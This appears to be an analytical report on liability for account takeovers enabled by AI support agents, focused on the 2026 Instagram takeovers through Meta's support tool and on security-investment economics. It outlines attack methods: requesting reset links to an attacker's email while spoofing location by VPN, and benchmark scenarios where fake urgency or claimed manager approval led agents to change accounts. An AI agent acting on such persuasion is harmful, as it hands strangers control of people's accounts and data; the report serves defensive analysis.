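# Who Bears the Cost When AI Support Agents Enable Account Takeovers

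## How account recovery works and who loses when it fails

Account takeover happens when someone other than the rightful holder gains control of an online account. The account may hold money, as at a bank or a payroll service, or private messages, photographs and an audience. Many takeovers start with a stolen or guessed password. But most services also offer account recovery, a procedure for customers who have forgotten their password or lost the phone they use to verify their identity. These customers get back in by proving that they own the account, so a thief who can pass for one of them doesn't need the password.

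Web forms and human clerks used to handle account recovery. Some companies now give part of the work to an AI support agent, a customer-service system that is built on a language model and can act on accounts as well as answer questions. In the spring of 2026, thieves used such a tool to seize Instagram accounts. The company that uses an agent to serve its customers (the deployer) chooses what the agent may do and what checks apply to it, but much of the harm from a takeover can fall on other people. If the deployer pays for little of that harm, it may have little reason to invest in better checks.

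### From request to access

Account recovery has four steps. Someone tells the service that they cannot log in. The service checks whether this person owns the account. If satisfied, it sends a password reset link, changes the email address on file, or turns off two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone, or it makes a similar change. The person then logs in with the new details. If the service mistakes a thief for the owner, the remaining steps give the thief access to the account. Changing the contact address is especially harmful because later codes and warnings may then go to the thief too.

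The identity check can fail by letting an impostor in (a false acceptance) or by keeping the rightful account holder out (a false rejection). A service can reduce false acceptances by requiring more proof, but this increases false rejections because some honest customers won't be able to provide it.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the federal standards agency NIST, sets out what proof a user can give to recover an account on US government systems. The user can present a recovery code saved at sign-up or a new code that the service sends to an address already on file. A trusted associate, named in advance, can receive the new code instead. If the account began with an identity check, the user can also repeat that check. NIST lets a service use another method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if the service has analyzed the risk and documented the method. The service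 must notify the account holder of every recovery and explain what to do if they did not request it. Because NIST expects recovery to be rare, it accepts inconvenience, including long waits. Private companies are free to set more lenient rules, and many do so.

Account recovery is difficult because the people who need it have lost their usual proof of identity. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on web authentication, notes that people regularly lose, replace and break the phones that hold their second factor, and that 2FA apps then fall back on text messages, email, passwords or manual recovery. A login is only as secure as the weakest of these methods. A service can instead refuse to restore access. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the 2FA devices and the backup codes loses the account without recourse.

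Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, opened accounts on 71 websites, turned on 2FA, waited a week and then tried to get back in without it. Where a site had no automatic procedure, they wrote to its support staff that they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet inside. They regained 37 accounts and lost 30; four sites never answered. In 26 of the 37 successes, access to the account's email inbox was enough. Four sites let them in at once with no questions. Three waited 3 to 14 days before turning off 2FA and emailed warnings in the meantime so that a real owner could object. Some sites argued that letting the researchers in could do no harm because the account was barely used, while others gave the same reason for refusing, arguing that losing it could do no harm.

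The researchers owned these accounts, so the 30 losses are false rejections, though 13 of them came after the researchers declined to send identity documents or similar records. The experiment measures false acceptance only indirectly, but a thief who had broken into the email inbox could have met the same demands at those 26 sites, and the second factor would have added very little protection.

### What an AI support agent changes

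A scripted form compares what the user types into its fixed fields with what is on file, and a customer whose problem doesn't fit the fields gets stuck. A human clerk can listen to an unusual story and use judgment, which helps both honest customers and skilled liars. An AI support agent reads free text as a clerk does, then issues a tool call, which is a structured instruction to another program, such as one to send a reset link to a given address. The tool call runs with whatever permissions the deployer has granted.

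AI support agents are attractive because account recovery can be slow without them. Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), a news site. In the same article, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, warns that chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff.

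There is some experimental evidence on how easily AI support agents can be manipulated. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as agents in simulated workplaces, including a support desk where the agent could look up accounts, verify identities, change email addresses and issue refunds. In one scenario, a self-described VIP wanted a refund in a hurry. In another, a caller claimed a manager had authorized an email change. Runs were scored by what happened to the accounts, regardless of what the agent told the caller. Attacks succeeded in 4.0 percent of runs when the agent worked without a user and in 16.9 percent when it talked with a simulated user.

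Those rates rest on only three scenarios, one of which features an honest customer, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The simulated user was a small language model with nothing to gain. Even so, 16.9 percent and 4.0 percent are both high for a step that gives away an account, because a thief can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at the higher rate and nothing locked the thief out, four attempts would give slightly better than even odds; at the lower rate, it would take seventeen.

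The agent differs from the clerk most in scale. A clerk who believes a false story gives away one account, and the next caller may reach someone warier. But anyone who learns of a weakness in an automated system can exploit it until the company notices. In the Instagram case, Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reported a total of 20,225 people affected, citing Meta's own filing.

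### A persuaded model or a missing check

Two different failures can let a thief take over an account, and they look the same to the victim. The thief's messages may lead the model to request an action that its instructions forbid. Or the model may do what the deployer intended, but the software that carries out its request doesn't check whether the person asking owns the account.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority for the outsider's benefit. Models do not inherently separate instructions from the other text they process, so filters and extra training can only lower the risk. The NCSC therefore recommends fixed safeguards in ordinary code, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature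 of AI prompt injection* reports, and says a model should have no more privileges than the party it is dealing with.

That last piece of advice is hard to apply to account recovery, because the person asking for help has not yet proved who they are and so has no privileges, while the agent's job is to do something for them. The check has to happen elsewhere, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, puts it in the system that receives the tool call. For example, if the agent asks for a reset link to go to a new address, the reset program compares that address with the one on file and refuses if they differ, even if a thief has persuaded the agent to make the request.

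Blame may depend on which failure occurred. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general states that its AI tool "functioned as intended" and that separate code failed to compare email addresses because of a bug. If an attacker persuaded the model, the deployer might try to pass the cost to the outside company that provides its support staff, support software or AI model. A deployer that omitted a check from its own code has no such company to pass it to. The difference matters less to the account holder, since in both cases the deployer decided which actions the agent could trigger.

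### Who loses, and what

| Who | What they can lose |
|---|---|
| Account holder | Money, private data, the account itself, standing with others, time spent on repair |
| The holder's contacts | Privacy of messages they sent; money, if the thief poses as a friend |
| Deployer | Repair and legal costs, refunds, customers' trust |
| Bank | Refunds of stolen money, time spent on investigation |
| Supplier | The contract, damages owed to the deployer, reputation |
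| Insurer | Payments on claims by any of the above |
| Public agencies | Control of their own accounts, staff time spent on complaints |

Thieves tend to move money quickly. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) says they wire funds to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets, where the money is hard to trace, and often change the password so the owner cannot log in to stop them. On a payroll account, the thief can redirect the wages. With enough personal details, the thief can also take out loans in the victim's name, according to the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud (ATO)*. A lender with no connection to the original account may then lose money.

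An account takeover also exposes other people's data. The thief can read direct messages from the holder's friends, who could not have protected them with a stronger password of their own. Losing access does the most harm to people who earn their living through the account, such as shop owners who sell through their page and cannot trade while a thief controls it. The thief can also damage the holder's reputation by posting under their name, as happened with the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. Victims also spend unpaid time in support queues.

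The part of all this that the deployer pays for is its private loss. The social loss is the whole harm, whoever pays.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records about 4,700 complaints of account takeover and $359.7 million in losses from it for 2025. Those losses averaged about $76,500 per complaint and made up 1.7 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses the center recorded for all crimes.

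The count is less reliable than it looks, because it fell during the year. In November 2025 the FBI had already announced more than 5,100 takeover complaints since January, with losses above $262 million. FBI analysts assign the categories and can revise them, which may explain the drop. The report's main table of crime types also gives each complaint a single label and has none for takeovers, so some are probably counted under identity theft (31,675 complaints), personal data breach (67,456) or SIM swap, the theft of a phone number (971).

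The high average suggests that most of the total comes from raided financial accounts. The FBI counts stolen social media accounts as takeovers, but a stolen Instagram page adds nothing to a dollar total unless the victim reports a sum. Lost hours, exposed messages and damaged reputations are missing for the same reason. The total also omits victims who never complain, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that their number is unknown. The gap between reported and actual losses may be enormous for scams overall. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. It is unknown whether takeover victims report more or less often than other people.

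For this report, the most serious gap in the data is how the thief gained access. The FBI lists guessed passwords, phishing, malware, credentials from old data breaches and tricks played on the account holder, but has no entry for accounts handed over through a company's own support channel. The annual report tags 22,364 complaints as related to AI, but the tag covers any complaint that mentions AI, so it doesn't distinguish a cloned voice from a careless support agent. No official figure shows what takeovers through AI support agents cost.

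### Terms for deciding who should pay

Dropping an identity check creates what economists call an *externality*, a cost that one party's decision puts on others who have no say in it. The deployer saves money on support, while account holders and their contacts bear much of the added risk.

One common answer is to put the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If a box in a supermarket aisle keeps tripping people, one employee can move it in seconds, whereas every shopper would have to watch the floor. With account recovery, this party will often be the deployer, since one check protects every account. The answer is less obvious when users also have an easy way to protect themselves. Krebs on Security reported that the Instagram attackers said their method failed against accounts with 2FA, which takes a user a few minutes to turn on.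 But every user would have to spend those minutes, and many never will.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Customers who are sure of a refund may not bother with 2FA, and an insured deployer may delay a repair. A liability shift, which is a rule that moves a loss from one party to another, can therefore make the party taking on the loss more careful and the party relieved of it less careful.

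The law has two main ways of deciding who bears a loss. Under *negligence*, a party pays only if it took too little care. A shopkeeper who promptly mops up a spill and puts out a sign owes nothing to a customer who slips anyway. Under *strict liability*, a party pays however careful it was, so a demolition firm whose blasting cracks a neighbor's window must pay for it even if the firm followed every precaution.

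Negligence requires a standard of care, and industry custom offers little help in setting one for account recovery, because Amft and colleagues found outcomes ranging from instant access to permanent lockout. A victim would have to show which check was missing and that a careful company would have had it, mostly from records that the deployer holds. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove this. The deployer and its supplier would then resolve between themselves whether an attacker manipulated the model or exploited a missing check in the code behind it.

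## The 2026 Instagram takeovers through Meta's AI support tool

The Instagram case has no supplier that might share the blame. Meta owns Instagram, and its filings do not name any outside company that built or ran the support tool.

Meta calls the tool High Touch Support. People who could not log in to Instagram could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have compared the address they gave with the one on the account and refused if the two differed. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general on June 5, 2026, that this check failed and the link went to the address the requester gave. Whoever received it could choose a new password and, unless the account had two-factor authentication, log in.

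The only other obstacle seems to have been a check on the attacker's location. Krebs on Security described a video, released on Telegram by pro-Iran hackers, in which the attacker first used a VPN to make their internet connection appear to come from near the target's home town. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, hackers had discovered that the chatbot relied on the account holder's location. Meta had claimed the previous December that its systems were better than ever at recognizing a user's device and familiar locations, but a public figure's home town is usually easy to find, and anyone can rent a VPN.

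### From the March announcement to the June notices

Meta (2026) launched its AI support assistant in March, promising better support and safety. The assistant would answer at any hour, typically in under five seconds, and would reset passwords on request, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun using it to help people who could not log in to either service, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada. Press reports treat the assistant as the same tool as High Touch Support, though the announcement doesn't mention that name.

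In the same announcement, Meta described early tests of a separate AI system for policing its platforms. That system had stopped an account takeover by detecting the combination of a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Thieves who used High Touch Support also changed passwords and, in thousands of cases, usernames. But they could use a VPN to avoid appearing to log in from a new location.

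It is unclear when the thefts began. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17 as the start, the date Meta supplied. But *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a finding by the news site 404 Media, based on Telegram messages, that the flaw was already several months old on June 1. The text of a New York Times article by Isaac and Tan, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, says hackers discovered the bug in May, while a photo caption says March. If Meta's date is right, May is too late. March is possible, since hackers may have known about the flaw for weeks before the first takeover Meta could trace.

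Meta discovered the problem on May 31, 44 days after the start date in its filing. Based on the total it reported to Maine, thieves had taken an average of about 460 accounts a day by then. Meta didn't explain in its letter what alerted it, but instructions spread across several Telegram channels on May 31, according to Krebs on Security, and the Obama White House account was defaced that weekend. Publicity may well have exposed what Meta's own monitoring had missed. People who post propaganda from a famous account want an audience, so they are more likely to draw attention to a working method than thieves who resell usernames and have every reason to keep it quiet.

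On June 1, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which cites TechCrunch. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports one Telegram channel's claim that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that anyone with a script could still use the route behind it.

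Nobody has confirmed that claim, and Meta's letter contradicts it. The company told Nebraska that it turned off the tool and canceled all outstanding reset links on the day of discovery. Some of the later alarms may have come from the cleanup, because Meta was making owners reset their passwords, and Stone warned that some people would receive reset messages or face security questions.

However, "resolved" was an overstatement. Stone also said on June 1 that the issue had "already been fixed", but in its June 5 letter Meta promised to fix the missing check before relaunching the tool. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), the message to users dated June 12, describes the bug as fixed. Most likely, Meta had stopped attackers from reaching the flaw by June 1 but had not yet fixed the flaw itself.

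Meta filed with several states on June 5. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) lists California, Maine and Vermont, and the Nebraska letter has the same date. Maine's form gives June 19 as the date for notifying users, a week later than the date on the notice itself. Instagram had reportedly begun sending some users password reset notifications earlier, in the first week of June, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

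### How many accounts, and where

Two totals are in circulation, and they seem to conflict.

| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 20,225 | People affected | Meta's filing in Maine |
| About 34,000 | Accounts affected | Internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times |
| About 20,000 | Accounts breached, out of the 34,000 | The same documents |
| More than 3,500 | Accounts whose usernames the hackers changed | The same documents |

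Breaking down the 34,000 resolves most of the conflict, because the documents' figure for breached accounts is close to the filing's. Isaac and Tan don't explain what happened to the other 14,000 accounts. The attacker may have obtained a reset link but never used it, or changed the password and then been blocked by 2FA.

Meta calls its count an upper bound. According to SecurityWeek, the company counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password was reset through the tool, and whose account was probably accessed by an outsider. Some of these users may have been recovering their own accounts.

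But the count is an upper bound only for that group. It leaves out anyone who lost an account despite having 2FA, and because the user notice covers only April 17 to May 31, it would also leave out a theft in March or June. Nor does it include the friends whose private messages were in the stolen accounts.

The filings also don't specify whether the 20,225 people are all in the United States. ClaimDepot presents the number as an American total without explaining why, but the state figures suggest that it isn't. Meta reported 30 affected users in Maine, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants, and 37 in Nebraska, which has about 2 million. If the whole country of 340 million had Maine's rate, about 7,300 users would be affected; at Nebraska's rate, about 6,300 would be.

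The thefts were probably not spread evenly, since thieves wanted famous accounts and short usernames, whose owners may cluster in places like California and New York. But the clustering would have to be extreme to explain the national total of 20,225. If every other state had the same rate as Maine and Nebraska combined, California and New York would need about twelve times that rate to reach the total.

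California's records are a weaker check. The California Attorney General requires a sample notice from any company that notifies more than 500 residents of the state, and Meta's notice is on file there. The combined rate for Maine and Nebraska would imply about 770 Californians. The filing is consistent with that number but also with a much higher one, so it only makes a very low American total unlikely.

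The figure is therefore probably worldwide, with about a third of the victims in the United States. But in March, Meta was offering login help only in the United States and Canada, and Canada is too small to account for the other 13,000 or so victims. Meta had promised to expand to more countries "soon" and may have done so by May, or attackers may have used an American internet connection to claim accounts that belonged to people elsewhere.

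### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the thieves

Early reports disagreed about how the hackers got past two-factor authentication (2FA). Tangermann wrote that changing the email address allowed them to complete the 2FA step, while Android Authority reported that the method bypassed 2FA altogether. Meta, however, told Nebraska that a hacker could log in only if the account holder had not turned on 2FA.

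The attackers' own description of their method supports Meta. They said it failed against accounts with 2FA, and they had little reason to understate what it could do. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA that Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. Some of the confusion may come from the code that the attackers received by email, which looks like a second factor but only let them reset the password.

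The main contrary evidence comes from two incidents reported by Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher who used to work at Meta. Someone changed the password on Wong's primary account, which could happen even if 2FA worked perfectly, because Instagram asks for the second factor at login, after the password reset. Wong also lost a secondary account with a four-letter username although 2FA was on, which is harder to explain. The thief may have used some other method, or Meta's description may be incomplete. Meta's total excludes accounts with 2FA by definition, so it can't resolve the question.

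So 2FA appears to have stopped this attack, with one unexplained exception, and Meta's notice urges users to turn it on. But Meta had made 2FA optional, and for users who left it off, the email comparison was the main safeguard against a stranger taking over the account.

### What "functioned as intended" covers

In its letter, Meta said the support tool worked and attributed the failure to "a separate code path". Stone similarly told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed, but not because of the AI agent.

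The evidence mostly supports this. The request that 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* took from one of the hackers' videos was short and ordinary, with no cover story and no attempt to override the model's instructions. Much of the press coverage nonetheless describes hackers tricking a chatbot, which suggests that the hackers talked the model into breaking its rules. The check was missing from other software, so a model better at resisting manipulation might have made no difference.

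Meta's statement, though, depends on defining the tool narrowly, as only the conversational part of High Touch Support. To a user, the tool is the whole process from asking for help to getting back into the account, and that process gave accounts to strangers. Under Meta's definition, the tool can work as intended while accepting an unfamiliar email address from someone who hasn't proved they own the account, because its designers meant other software to catch the mismatch.

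Relying on other software was sound in principle, and OWASP's guidance recommends it because users can't persuade ordinary code to ignore a rule. But it works only if someone confirms that the rule is there. A tester could have found the fault by requesting a reset link to the wrong address and checking whether it arrived. Meta hasn't said whether anyone tried this before launch or how old the bug was. The bug may have been introduced with the tool, or it may have existed earlier but been harmless until the tool gave strangers a way to reach it.

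The missing safeguard, a comparison of two email addresses, would have taken very little code, so its absence is ambiguous evidence about incentives. A firm that pays for only a small part of the harm may skimp on testing, but programmers also make mistakes at firms that would pay for all of it. Android Authority mentions that Meta had recently laid off more than 8,000 employees and moved another 7,000 to AI projects, and relays unconfirmed reports that Instagram's Trust and Safety division had shrunk by 60 percent. None of these reports connects the cuts to the missing check.

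### Who bore the cost

No one has published a dollar figure for the total harm, so this section can only describe the kind of loss each party bore.

| Party | Cost or gain | Help or payment from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Lost control, exposed data, changed usernames, time spent on repair | Accounts secured; no payment offered in the notice |
| Their contacts | Possible exposure of messages they had sent | None announced |
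| Brands and officials | Loss of control; in some cases, propaganda under their names | Accounts secured |
| Sellers of stolen usernames | A gain, allegedly from names worth more than $500,000 | None |
| Buyers of stolen usernames | The price paid, if Instagram takes the name back | None |
| Meta | Repairs, legal notices, a suspended tool, bad publicity | Bears these itself |
| State attorneys general | Staff time spent on filings and complaints | None announced |

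The thieves could read direct messages, birth dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. They may also have entered Facebook or Threads accounts linked to the Instagram accounts.

Account holders also had to do much of the repair work. In its notice, Meta asks them to verify their identity, choose new passwords, secure any linked accounts, review recent changes and watch for suspicious messages. If each of the 20,225 people spent one hour on this, the total would be about ten years of full-time work. 404 Media reported that some victims could find no way to reach a human being, a problem caused by the same automation that had let the thieves in.

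More than 3,500 accounts lost their usernames. Customers use a username to find a shop or performer, and a short one can be valuable in itself. Meta's letter and notice both describe securing the accounts, but neither mentions returning the usernames.

The well-known victims suffered a different kind of harm. Hackers used the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, to post insults about President Trump and claims that the White House was under Shiite control. On the account of John Bentivegna, the Space Force's most senior enlisted member, they compared the war in Iran to Vietnam. The cosmetics chain Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe also lost control of their accounts. Krebs on Security called the defacement of the two government-related accounts brief. A false post from a dormant account is fairly easy to disown, but a security company may find it harder to explain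 the theft of its own account.

Some of the thieves made money, or hoped to. The hackers claimed to have seized short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, but resale value doesn't measure the harm to owners. A thief may get $10,000 for a name that its owner would not have sold for $100,000, and the exposure of private messages adds to the owner's loss without raising the price. According to Isaac and Tan, stolen handles often go to cryptocurrency promoters and political operatives. A buyer may lose the name if Instagram restores it to its owner, but no figures show how often that happened in these takeovers.

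Meta's known costs were for cleanup. It paid lawyers and engineers, put the affected accounts through a security check and went without the tool for some time. It offered no identity-theft protection, according to Maine's form. Such protection would have helped little, since it typically watches for loans taken out in the victim's name, and Meta's list of exposed data includes no Social Security numbers or bank details. It also can't return a username or make a private message private again. In its notice, Meta apologized for "any concern" but offered no money for those losses. It may yet owe more under consumer or privacy law.

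Public agencies had complained about such costs long before the AI tool existed. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general wrote to Meta about account takeovers and demanded that it substantially increase its spending on preventing them and helping victims (*41 state attorneys general tell Meta to do better*, 2024). Complaints from locked-out users were taking up their staff's time, and they told Meta, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company."

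An AI support agent was one possible way to meet that demand, and its benefits should be weighed against its harms. Meta told The New York Times that 30 percent more users in the United States and Canada recovered hacked accounts in 2025 because of its AI agents. If so, the agents spared many people a long or permanent lockout. But Meta gave no underlying numbers, and the increase came before the 2026 launch, so it is impossible to tell whether the agents helped recover more accounts than High Touch Support let attackers take over.

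### What Meta did next

Meta kept offering AI support after the takeovers. According to the internal documents seen by The New York Times, the company decided to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. This chat may be the tool that Meta told the states it had disabled, although the names differ. Meta also promised the states it would review similar recovery procedures across its platforms, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

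In the same weeks, Meta introduced an AI agent that other businesses can use to serve their customers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Meta supplies this agent and the businesses deploy it, so a similar failure could lead them to dispute who was at fault, which did not happen in the Instagram case. In August, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026) announced that an AI assistant had become the main support channel for outside developers who build on Meta's platforms. The assistant helps with tasks including account setup and permissions.

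It is unclear whether High Touch Support has returned. Meta's undated product page *Customer support* advertises an assistant that can reset passwords, change contact information and help people regain access to their accounts. However, the text may predate the takeovers, since it describes help for logged-out users as limited to select cases in the United States and Canada, as the March announcement did.

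These decisions make sense if Meta judged that the assistant's benefits exceeded the cost of another such failure, or at least Meta's share of that cost. That share looks small so far. As of early December 2026, six months after the filings, searches had found no lawsuit or regulatory inquiry over the takeovers.

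## How much a firm will spend on safeguards when others bear part of the loss

A deployer that pays for a tenth of the harm from account takeovers has some reason to prevent them, but far less than the people who bear the rest. Researchers have studied this kind of mismatch since the early 2000s, and some of the first evidence came from cash machines.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The paper concludes that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. *The Economics of Information Security*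 (Anderson and Moore, 2006) attributes the British result to moral hazard, because bank staff became careless when they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

Banks with a lot of fraud may spend more on security because of it, so this was not a clean experiment. Gandal, Moore and colleagues describe the same problem for firms generally in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. Spending and attacks often rise together in their data because firms invest after a breach. The British banks may therefore not have wasted their money. But liability might explain why American banks had so little fraud to begin with, which reverse causation does not.

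### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned the spending decision into a short calculation. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. Let L be what a successful attack would cost the firm, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. With no added protection, the firm expects to lose vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm picks the z that maximizes

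(v − S(z, v))L − z

A firm deciding how much to spend on safeguards weighs the loss that the spending prevents against its cost. It keeps spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Each dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so at some point the firm stops and accepts the remaining risk.

The optimal level of spending depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb analyze two classes of curve, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is and β is at least 1. For both, they prove that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL.

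The limit is easiest to derive for the curve S = v^(αz + 1), where each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Let w be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of spending prevents. If w is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing. Otherwise, the best budget z is (ln w)/w times vL. As w rises, the fraction (ln w)/w increases to 1/e when w equals e (about 2.7), then falls because very effective protection requires less spending. For the other class, the limit is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 37 percent as β grows.

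A firm may also spend nothing to protect its most vulnerable information. With S = v^(αz + 1), α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, Gordon and Loeb find that the firm spends nothing if vulnerability v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At the high end, protection costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Security questions may be an example, since a firm can't make a user's home town secret again at any reasonable cost.

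### A deployer that pays a tenth of the loss

In this example, an AI support agent without added safeguards has a 40 percent chance each year of letting thieves take over accounts on a large scale. Spending z dollars on safeguards lowers that chance to S = v/(1 + αz), where v = 0.4 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 halves the risk. A breach causes a total loss of $20 million, of which the deployer bears $2 million. The total is roughly what the Instagram takeovers would have cost if each of the 20,225 people in Meta's filing had lost $1,000 in time, privacy and business, though the $1,000 is a guess.

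The deployer stops spending when one more dollar prevents one dollar of its own expected loss. For this curve, that happens when 1 + αz equals the square root of vαL. Here vαL is 8, so the deployer spends about $183,000 and the yearly chance of a breach falls to about 14 percent. If it had to pay the full $20 million, vαL would be 80, so it would spend about $794,000 and the chance would fall to 4.5 percent.

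| Deployer's private loss | Spending on safeguards | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected yearly cost to everyone, safeguards included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (1% of the social loss) | $0 | 40% | $8.0 million |
| $1 million (5%) | $100,000 | 20% | $4.1 million |
| $2 million (10%) | $183,000 | 14% | $3.0 million |
| $5 million (25%) | $347,000 | 8.9% | $2.1 million |
| $10 million (50%) | $532,000 | 6.3% | $1.8 million |
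| $20 million (100%) | $794,000 | 4.5% | $1.7 million |

A deployer whose own share of the loss is below $250,000 spends nothing on safeguards, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. The total cost to everyone, including the deployer, is highest in this range. It is more than $6 million a year higher when the deployer bears 1 percent of the loss than when it bears all of it.

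The last few rows hardly differ in total cost. Raising the deployer's share from 10 to 50 percent achieves about 92 percent of the benefit of raising it to 100 percent. If real safeguards follow a similar curve, a law could achieve most of the benefit without making the deployer pay for everything. This matters because some harms, such as exposed messages, are hard to price.

### What the model assumes

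Gordon and Loeb consider a single decision about a single kind of attack. The firm knows roughly what a breach would cost, and it can make an attack less likely to succeed but can't change how likely an attack is to occur. It is risk-neutral, so it treats a certain loss of $50,000 the same as an even chance of losing $100,000. These assumptions fit a support agent only loosely. Once a working method spreads on Telegram, the number of attacks depends on how well the method works, so a better check would also reduce the number of attempts.

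They also assume that protection comes in small increments with no fixed cost. But many safeguards are all or nothing. If a $700,000 project would eliminate an expected loss of $800,000, and half the project would achieve nothing, the firm should spend 88 percent of the expected loss. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, acknowledge that the 37 percent rule has exceptions, although mathematicians have extended it to many other curves. The rule is therefore a poor way to budget for account recovery. Whatever the curve, though, bearing a smaller share of the loss never gives a firm a reason to spend more on prevention.

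*Investing in Cybersecurity* also describes a later version of the model that covers harm to outsiders. That version finds the best level of spending for society by adding everyone else's losses to the firm's own, as in the last row of the table.

Gordon and Loeb mention that security goals often conflict, but their original model leaves this conflict out of its equations, which is a more serious gap for account recovery. They give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but unusable. A recovery procedure that refused everyone would have the same problem.

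### Lockouts as a second cost

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 recovery requests, 10,000 of them from thieves. The figures below are invented, but they show how the two kinds of error trade off.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves let in (false acceptances) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Owners kept out (false rejections) | 19,800 | 99,000 |

The strict check prevents 1,800 takeovers and causes 79,200 extra lockouts, or 44 for each takeover prevented. It catches 98 percent of thieves instead of 80 percent, but it also rejects 10 percent of owners instead of 2 percent. The extra lockouts far exceed the prevented takeovers because honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. A 10 percent rejection rate is plausible, since Amft and colleagues failed to recover a far larger share of their own accounts.

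The strict check is worth having only if a takeover does more than 44 times as much harm as a lockout. If a lockout costs the owner $50, a takeover has to cost more than $2,200. A bank account with a large balance would easily meet that test, but a rarely used social media account might not.

Making the deployer liable for takeovers alone can lead it to adopt a check that does more harm than it prevents. Say a takeover does $1,000 of harm and locking out an account's owner does $50. The strict check would prevent $1.8 million of harm from takeovers but cause almost $4 million from lockouts, so the service should stay lenient. But if the deployer pays for takeovers in full and loses only $5 in business per lockout, the strict check saves it $1.8 million and costs it $396,000. It adopts the strict check, and total losses rise by about $2.2 million.

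A deployer that bears almost none of the loss from takeovers can make the opposite mistake. If a takeover does $5,000 of harm and the deployer bears $100 of it, the strict check would save the deployer only $180,000 and lose it the same $396,000 in business. The deployer therefore keeps the lenient check, even though the strict one would prevent $9 million of harm from takeovers and cause $4 million of harm from lockouts.

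A deployer that bears the same fraction of the harm from takeovers and from wrongful lockouts will choose well between two existing checks, even if that fraction is small. But a small fraction gives it too little reason to build a better check. Rejecting more requests costs a deployer very little, whereas issuing recovery codes or running a waiting period with warnings to the owner takes engineers and support staff. If the deployer pays only for takeovers, refusing people may be the cheapest way to comply. A liability rule would work better alongside some penalty for wrongful lockouts, or a deadline for a human to review them.

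### When users can protect themselves

The calculation so far leaves out what users can do to protect themselves, such as turning on 2FA. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard theory for accidents that both sides can help prevent. The injurer spends x on care, the victim spends y, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x, y). The best outcome for society minimizes x + y + p(x, y)h.

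If the injurer always pays for the harm in full, only the injurer has an incentive to be careful. Courts can address this by refusing compensation to careless victims, a defense called contributory negligence. They can instead use an ordinary negligence rule, under which victims bear the loss if the injurer took enough care. In Shavell's model, either rule leads both sides to take the right amount of care if courts know what that amount is.

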